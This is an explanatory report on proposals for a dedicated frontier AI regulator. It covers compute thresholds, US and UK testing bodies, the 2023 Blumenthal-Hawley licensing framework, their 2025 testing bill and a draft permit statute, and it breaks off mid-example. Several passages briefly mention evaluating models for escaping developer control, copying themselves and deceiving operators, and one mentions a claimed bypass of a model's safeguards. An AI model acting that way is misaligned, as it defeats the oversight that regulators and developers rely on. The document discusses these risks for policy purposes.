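# Proposals for a dedicated frontier AI regulator with broad rulemaking authority

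## What is a frontier AI regulator, and does any country have one?

A frontier AI regulator would be a public body with legal power over the companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies in the United States and Britain have proposed creating one. Under many of the proposals, the legislature would pass a fairly short law and the regulator would write much of the binding detail, as financial supervisors and car safety agencies already do. No Western country had set one up by December 2026. The United States and Britain each have a government team that tests new models, but only when developers agree to provide them. The European Union comes closest. Its enforcer can fine a developer or take a model off the market, but legislators wrote most of the duties it enforces.

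### Frontier models, compute thresholds and delegated rules

A common definition of frontier models, used in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, is general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The think tank places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. Because the definition is relative, it stays current as the field advances, but it makes a poor legal test. A developer about to start training cannot know whether the result will match the best model on the market six months later.

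Legislators have therefore usually settled on a compute threshold, because a company can measure compute in advance. The threshold is a legal trigger set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For models of the standard design, engineers estimate this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and well under the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

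The amount of compute used to build a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The alternative is to test what the model can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses this approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Such a test is aimed at the hazard itself, but somebody has to build a model before anybody can test it. Developers also cannot check their own models against a benchmark they have not seen, so the order lets them ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

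Delegated rulemaking is the making of binding rules by a minister or agency under a power granted by statute. Breaking such a rule is breaking the law, even though no legislator voted on its wording. In the United States, for example, Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the power to prescribe national car safety standards, and the agency sets the figures in them. It also crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls and shares the data with the public. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts this approach with the testing of AI models. An executive order is weaker than a statute because a president can use it to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but not to create a new power over private companies.

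### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

Regulators differ in how far they can override a company's own decisions. The proposals for frontier AI draw on five powers:

1. Obtain information: California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys, with provisions on incident reporting.
2. Set standards: NHTSA prescribes how well a new car must protect the people in it.
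3. Order corrections: NHTSA can make a carmaker recall a model and repair a defect at the company's expense.
4. Grant or refuse licences: a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.
5. Stop training or release: in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

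The ranking is rough. The other powers depend on the power to obtain information, even though it looks modest, because a regulator cannot order the repair of a failing it cannot find. Licensing and stopping also differ in who has to act. Under a licensing law, the developer has to make its case and wait for approval, whereas under a power to stop, it can go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. A stop order is more drastic in any single case, since it can reach a model that millions of people already use, but a regulator that seldom issues one may constrain the industry less than a regulator that has to license every model.

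### How a rule becomes binding

US agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the statute that authorises it. Anyone may then send comments. The agency must consider them and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Companies can challenge it in court, which may strike it down if the agency went beyond its statute or failed to explain itself. An agency with "good cause", such as an emergency, may skip the comment stage.

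British ministers make most delegated legislation by statutory instrument, and the Act that grants the power sets how much say Parliament has. Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and it stays law unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve the instrument, usually in draft. Parliament can almost never amend the text under either procedure, so members must accept or reject it whole, and they nearly always accept it. After annulling an instrument in 1979, the House of Commons did not annul another for decades.

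Some British regulators make rules without a minister's signature. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, brokers and insurers, make the rules it thinks necessary or expedient to advance its objectives, which include protecting consumers. The FCA publishes a draft with a cost-benefit analysis and consults on it, and then its board makes the rule without a vote in Parliament. The FCA used this process to create the Consumer Duty, a 2023 requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

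The FCA's power is a good example of broad rulemaking authority, which lets a regulator decide who is covered, what they must do and when the duties change. An AI statute would give an agency only narrow authority if it obliged every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP to report serious incidents within 15 days and let the agency prescribe the form. If the statute instead told the agency to make whatever rules it considered necessary to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, the agency could start with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, demand safety tests, and a year later replace the threshold with a capability test, all without going back to the legislature.

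The breadth of a regulator's authority is separate from its strength. A regulator might have wide freedom to write rules but be able to impose only small fines, or it might be able to ban products but only on grounds fixed in the statute. Executive Order 14409, for example, does not define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's director therefore has great latitude over which models to designate, but the order attaches no compulsory duty to the designation.

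### The position in December 2026

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers provide this access voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join the voluntary scheme under the June order.

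CAISI also had no statute when the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to give it one. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he later withdrew. A statute would make the testing center harder to abolish, but it would not by itself require developers to submit models.

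CAISI is also not an independent agency, meaning one whose leaders are protected from dismissal or direction by the sitting government. A director it hired in April 2026 was out within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and found that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

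Washington still has some power over frontier models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models needed a licence for export, re-export or domestic transfer. The restriction covered every foreign person, including those inside the United States. According to Axios, officials acted after another company claimed that it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic said that it could comply only by cutting off all its customers, so in practice the licensing requirement worked as a stop order. The company restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after Commerce relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

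Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that a given activity needs a licence. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never with this breadth. Commerce did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it, so other developers had no standard to check their own models against.

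Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider release followed only after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has de facto licensing without a statute, in stark contradiction of the June order. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the two companies behaved, though the description rests on one compelled case and one request. The claim that this contradicts the order is legally weaker, because section 3(c) provides only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. It does not forbid licensing under another statute, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

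The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework the order called for, but did not release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, beginning with which models it covers. A regulator using notice-and-comment would have had to publish a draft before its rules could bind anyone. Three proposals before Congress would create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None was law in early December.

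Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has more money than CAISI but no more legal power. It evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release, but developers can legally refuse. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) classifies it as an advisory body. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), the government's 2023 white paper on AI rejected a new regulator in favour of existing ones. Parliament has still not passed an Act on frontier AI. Putting AISI on a statutory footing, with an Act that establishes it and sets out its duties and any powers, remains a proposal.

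The European Commission is the nearest Western equivalent to a frontier AI regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to correct a failing, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers need no licence before release, and the Commission has much less freedom to write rules than the FCA. The Act itself requires providers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the compute threshold and update the lists of required documents, but the EU's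 legislators would have to amend the Act to add a new kind of duty.

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Its rules also cover public chatbots far less capable than frontier models, and they deal heavily with content. South Korea and Japan have each passed a short framework law and left the detail to decrees, plans or guidelines.

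## What did senators Blumenthal and Hawley propose in 2023?

In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that build advanced AI models to get a licence from an independent federal body. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley, of Missouri, was its senior Republican. Their plan was one page long, and no licensing bill followed. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require testing but not a licence.

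### What the witnesses asked for in May 2023

The plan grew out of the panel's hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. They disagreed about what the government should regulate and who should do it, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

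When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specific rules, Altman gave him three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as a check on whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman told another senator that a compute threshold for licensing would be the easiest to use, though he preferred one based on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers. He had in mind later systems, as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work), and said the models of 2023 were not the reason for licensing.

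Marcus modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a product to about 100 million people, a company would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the product's benefits outweigh its harms, for review by qualified outsiders. An agency would monitor the product after release and could order a recall. Because the review requirement depended on the size of the release, a company could continue its research without permission, whereas Altman's proposed licence would also cover development.

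Montgomery argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, in which the law regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, rather than the underlying technology. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she answered "I don't think so" and pointed to existing regulators. But she later accepted that some tools might need a licence, agreed that existing regulators were short of resources and legal powers, and told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency. Her main worry was that waiting for a new body would delay action on harms that AI was already causing.

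Hawley and Blumenthal, who later wrote the framework, both had doubts about agencies. Hawley said that regulators usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the developers instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless Congress also gave the agencies money and scientists. Those scientists would be hard to find outside the industry. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

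The panel held a second hearing in July. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Office of Senator Hawley, lists among the witnesses Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hawley used part of his time to question them about the hold large technology companies have over smaller AI developers.

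### The licensing clauses

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The text published by Blumenthal's office covers licensing in one paragraph.

The proposal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This combines Altman's approach with Montgomery's, since a developer could be covered because of what its model can do or how people use it. The scheme also extends well beyond frontier AI. For example, a small company selling face-matching software to police forces would have to register, as OpenAI would.

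To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. All four concern how the company runs itself. Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass, and Marcus for a case that reviewers must accept, but the senators would have required only that a company have a testing programme. They did not say whether a company would need its licence before training a model or only before releasing it.

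Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, described the weakness of such conditions at a third hearing on 12 September, four days after the announcement. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he calls audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies tend to reduce to box-checking. He wanted Congress to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, but he praised the framework for using several tools. His objection is serious for the licensing paragraph taken alone, because a company could meet every condition in it and still release a dangerous model.

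The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which read literally covers applicants but not companies that already hold a licence. It would also monitor and report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. Blumenthal had told Altman in May that mass unemployment was his biggest nightmare about AI.

The body would also work with other enforcers. The senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licensing at the September hearing but warned against expecting one agency to cover everything. He said nobody would want to move the approval of new drugs out of the Food and Drug Administration, so the FDA would have to learn to assess AI itself. Blumenthal agreed and said existing regulators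 would also still be needed for aviation, consumer products and toys.

The senators also proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" through which officials move to and from the companies they regulate. This answers Hawley's complaint in May only in principle, because the senators did not say how long an official would have to wait before joining a developer, or whether staff could own shares in one. Strict rules on either point would make it harder to hire the experts whom Blumenthal considered essential.

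The other four parts of the framework go beyond licensing:

- **Liability:** The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court over harms such as breaches of privacy. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not cover AI.
- **National security:** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.
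- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose essential facts about their models, mark deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents.
- **Consumers and children:** People could ask for a human to review an important decision made by AI, and companies would face strict limits on generative AI involving children.

### What the senators left open

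Microsoft's Smith said approvingly that the framework "doesn't attempt to answer every question by design". Blumenthal described it as a draft for comment and said that the two senators had no pride of authorship. Even so, the missing pieces include most of what would decide how powerful the regulator was:

- **The threshold.** The framework contains no figure for compute, capability or company size. GPT-4 was the most capable public model when the senators chose it as their example, but many developers have since matched it, so a line drawn there would now catch far more companies.
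- **Grounds for refusal.** Smith compared the scheme to a driving licence, which a person must have before taking a car on the road. But a driving examiner can fail a candidate, and the senators did not say what would count as failing.
- **Rulemaking.** The body may audit, cooperate, monitor and report. No clause gives it an express power to write binding rules.
- **Appeals.** A company that loses its licence has no stated route to challenge the decision.
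- **Budget.** The senators named no sum and did not say whether licence fees would help to pay for the work.
- **Legal form.** The transparency part refers to "the new oversight body", which suggests a new agency, but the licensing paragraph requires only an independent one. Blumenthal told the September hearing that it could go by many names.

Congress would have to settle the budget and legal form, because an agency cannot create or fund itself. Companies could appeal in court by default, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets them challenge final agency decisions. Unless Congress filled the other three gaps first, the oversight body would have to decide which models were sophisticated, how much testing was enough and what result should stop a release before it could issue its first licence. In its response to the framework, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,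 a research group at Georgetown University, similarly said that the government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license developers appropriately.

Blumenthal evidently expected the body to make such decisions. At the September hearing he said that existing regulators had their own rules, but that an oversight entity was needed to adapt some of them and adopt new ones. The framework therefore implies broad rulemaking authority without granting it. That is a weak legal basis, because an American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. It became weaker in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A developer that lost its licence under one of the body's own rules would have had a good argument that Congress never authorised the rule.

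Two bills introduced in 2023 gave regulators more explicit rulemaking power than Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal, but they targeted digital platforms. Two days after the May hearing, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act with Peter Welch of Vermont, who had said at the hearing that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. The bill would have created a five-member commission to write rules for digital platforms, which it defined to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. In July, Graham and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their commission would also have made rules, and it would have licensed the largest online platforms, with the power to revoke a licence for repeated serious misconduct. Graham had proposed similar licensing for AI in May,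 when he compared building a model to building a nuclear power plant. Neither bill set up a procedure for deciding whether a new AI model was safe to release, the problem Altman and Marcus had described. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### From a licence to a compulsory test

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. Kennedy had been less optimistic at the September hearing, where he said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected small steps instead.

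On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower measure. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of that threshold. On that estimate, the bill would not cover GPT-4, which the senators had used in 2023 as their example of a model needing oversight.

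Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, its training data, its weights (the model's parameters) and details of how it was built. Department staff would then test for dangers that include loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by the system to deceive its operators. They would run classified tests and have expert teams try to break the safeguards, then give the developer a formal report. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, without meeting these obligations. The bill's only penalty for a violation is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated upper limit.

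The main difference from a licence is that a developer must take the test but need not pass it. The bill contains no approval step, although the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as requiring companies to submit information for "testing and approval". If the department found that a model could help build a biological weapon, the developer could still release it. However, the bill does not define participation, which might give officials more leverage. The department could argue that a developer who releases a model halfway through testing has stopped participating, and a court would probably have to decide.

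The senators also kept the rulemaking power unusually narrow. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The resolution would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a law. This avoids the doubtful implied powers of the 2023 proposal, but it would slow the department's response if developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

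The senators proposed a regulator in 2023 and left its rules for later, but their 2025 bill would gather evidence first and leave a future Congress to decide whether to create a regulator. The bill treats licensing as a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and would say whether the work needed a new office or agency. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

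The bill might nevertheless be the beginning of a dedicated regulator. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist's blog, notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers and no new funding. The post still calls the scheme de facto regulation, because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on a site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, is more favourable. It gives a personal view, not the institute's, and welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation that can support effective governance. The blog's prediction of active regulation is plausible, because a department with several years of test results would be the obvious place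 to put a licensing office, but the lack of money makes it less certain. Blumenthal's warning of May 2023 about agencies without resources applies to his own programme, which would have to find experts able to test the most advanced models within the Energy Department's existing budget.

The liability part of the 2023 framework has since led to separate bills. In July 2025 the two senators introduced legislation on data rights and on the use of pirated copyrighted works to train AI, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. In the same week as the testing bill, Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make it easier to sue AI companies over harm from their products. He had suggested a similar approach in May 2023 as an alternative to an agency.

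The Senate sent the testing bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had introduced a bill earlier that month to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, so he was unlikely to push for a new obligation. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

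## How would a licensing agency work, from training run to release?

A licensing agency would examine a frontier model before training, before release, and after a serious incident. Each time, someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework left nearly all of those decisions open, but a July 2023 research paper lays out the general scheme in more detail, and an April 2024 draft statute turns a similar scheme into permits, deadlines and penalties. A December 2024 Senate bill offers a much narrower version.

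### The 2023 blueprint

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from three features that make frontier models hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is public. And a model can spread beyond its developer's control through theft, a leak or open release, after which nobody can recall it. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

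They propose that governments bring together AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would also need to know what developers are doing, so companies would register and report on their frontier projects, auditors would check them, and the law would protect whistleblowers. They offer several ways to make companies comply. The mildest is voluntary certification, which they expect to be too weak alone. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that could publicise violations, fine companies and shut the worst offenders out of the market, and the strictest is to require a licence.

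A licence could cover deployment, development or both. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards before releasing the model widely. This would probably not be enough for the most dangerous models, because thieves could steal a model before release, or a company could use one internally for months without releasing it. A development licence would therefore require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Similar rules already exist in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

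The proposed standards say what a developer would have to show. It would assess which dangerous capabilities the model has and how reliably the model does what its users and developer intend, and outside experts would check the results. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model made harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. The findings would then determine the release:

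- If severe risk is very unlikely, the developer can release the model without further restrictions from frontier regulation.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real uncertainty, the developer monitors the model closely for a period such as 12 months and keeps its weights from high-risk parties.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds safeguards such as identity checks on customers. The paper's example is an assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
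- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users find new abilities in a model and because new techniques can make it more capable.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, they warned, might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that a regulator without enough experts could fall under the industry's influence, that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and that a government could abuse its control over who may build AI. The scheme also assumes that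 frontier models will stay expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, Anderljung and colleagues would put more effort into regulating how people use AI and defending against dangerous uses.

They disagreed on what to regulate. Some wanted to define frontier AI by its potential for severe harm, while others preferred to cover any project that pushes beyond existing capabilities, which avoids having to predict the harm. They mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as one simple option, with a formula that could lower it as training became more efficient. They made no firm recommendation and left open which agency should do the work. The paper therefore supports immediate licensing less strongly than its list of powers might suggest. It supports investing in standards and tests first, so that a licensing agency would have something to enforce.

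### A draft statute with four permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024. It was model legislation, written for members of Congress to adopt or borrow from, and had no sponsor at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

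On this reading, the draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head with the Senate's consent. The draft's rules against regulatory capture are much more specific than those of the 2023 framework. Senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. To compete for the rest, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay in many posts.

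The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- Low concern: the final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has no special duties.
- Medium concern: the run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP and the system does not meet the test for a higher tier. The developer registers its training plan and tests the system every month.
- High concern: the system has a capability that could pose a major security risk, or it is at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
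- Extremely high concern: the agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to set the conditions for deploying such systems.

The agency would have broad rulemaking authority. The evidence for the exact procedure is thin, because Mowshowitz initially skipped the two rulemaking sections and relied on a summary by Google's Gemini model. According to that summary, the administrator could update technical definitions and speed up some rules, while Congress could review and disapprove them. The rest of the draft is consistent with broad authority, since it requires the agency to write the scoring rules for permits and to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 testing bill, by contrast, a new definition would have no effect until Congress approved it.

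The draft provides for application fees but does not set their level. Research projects, open-source projects and fast-track applicants would not pay. The fast track is a form of less than two pages for specialised systems such as fraud detection or weather forecasting. Replying to a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the draft explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. That overstates the exemption if developers of those systems still have to file the short form.

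Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the plan "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Mowshowitz replied that Cato says this sort of thing about most regulation, which leaves the constitutional question open. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could try to extend that reasoning to a model's weights.

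### One model's route through the permits

Suppose that an invented developer, Larkmoor, plans a model with 1 trillion parameters and will train it on 20 trillion tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Those six operations account for the factor of six in the usual estimate:

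6 × 10¹² parameters × (2 × 10¹³) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and engineers then count only the active ones. If Larkmoor's model used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The table shows how the draft would divide each decision between the statute and the agency.

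| Step | What the draft statute fixes | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP for medium concern; a score of 80% on a listed benchmark for high concern | Later changes to the thresholds; whether a model is near the frontier |
| Application | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | The fee |
| Evidence | The subjects to score | The weight of each subject and the pass mark |
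| Decision | Three judges, drawn at random, with 60 days to decide | Who serves as a judge; the result |
| Conditions | A list of permissible precautions | Which of them apply |
| Release | One final version and one group of users per permit | What counts as a substantial change |
| Incident | Credit for a detection and reporting plan; strict liability for harm | Whether the plan is good enough |
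| Suspension | Emergency powers and their time limits | Which measures to take, within the president's control |
| Appeal | A standing appeals board, then the courts | Whether the board considers the case afresh |

**Threshold.** Larkmoor's run would use 120 times the compute that puts a model in the medium-concern tier. It would cross that line after about 167 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training data. Compute alone does not put the model in the high-concern tier, so Larkmoor has to judge whether the finished model will be near the frontier. If it registers the run as medium concern, it must tell the agency the model's purpose, maximum compute and location. If the model then scores 80% on one of the listed benchmarks in a monthly test, Larkmoor must stop training and report the result. That could leave a costly data centre idle for months, so a company aiming for the frontier would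 do better to apply for permits at the start.

**Application.** Larkmoor needs four permits, one each for its cluster of chips, the training run, holding the finished weights and deploying the model. If it applied for them one at a time and each panel took the full 60 days, the reviews would take 240 days. It would also need a new training permit to add a feature that the original did not mention. Mowshowitz found it unclear what counts as a feature.

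For the training permit, the judges would score Larkmoor's statement of the model's maximum intended capabilities, its explanation of why these are safe, and its theory of how they will develop during training. Larkmoor would also need plans to halt the run if the theory proved wrong and to stop the model from escaping. For the deployment permit, Larkmoor would have to show evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it sticks to its intended goals under any plausible conditions. The judges would also consider whether Larkmoor could trace misuse and shut the model down, and whether the model could help to build weapons, improve other AI systems or copy itself. They would take Larkmoor's resources and reputation into account too.

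It is hard for a company to plan around a score when the statute sets no pass mark. Larkmoor could spend heavily on training, do well on most subjects and still be refused permission to deploy. Mowshowitz wanted more of the subjects to be firm requirements and worried that officials could use the reputation score to favour established companies or punish ones they disliked. But a reckless developer could satisfy every item on a fixed checklist while ignoring its purpose. Dividing the process into stages gives Larkmoor some early warning, since a panel that distrusted its plans could refuse the training permit before Larkmoor had spent most of the money.

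The scoring would be harshest if Larkmoor wanted to publish the model's weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards, and Larkmoor could not trace the users or shut the model down. The draft requires the agency to weigh the benefits of openness and forbids automatic refusals, and Green-Lowe stressed that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly to open-source developers. Mowshowitz, who supports restrictions on the most dangerous models, thought that no high-concern model with open weights could do well under any reasonable scoring. That seems right for the subjects in the draft. An exemption from fees does not help a project that cannot meet the other tests.

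**Decision and conditions.** The administrator would appoint a pool of human "AI Judges", and private technical evaluators would help each panel. Suppose Larkmoor's panel approves the model for business customers, as long as the company pays for an outside audit, lets specialists try to break into its systems and buys liability insurance. The draft allows all three conditions, as well as compute limits and watermarks.

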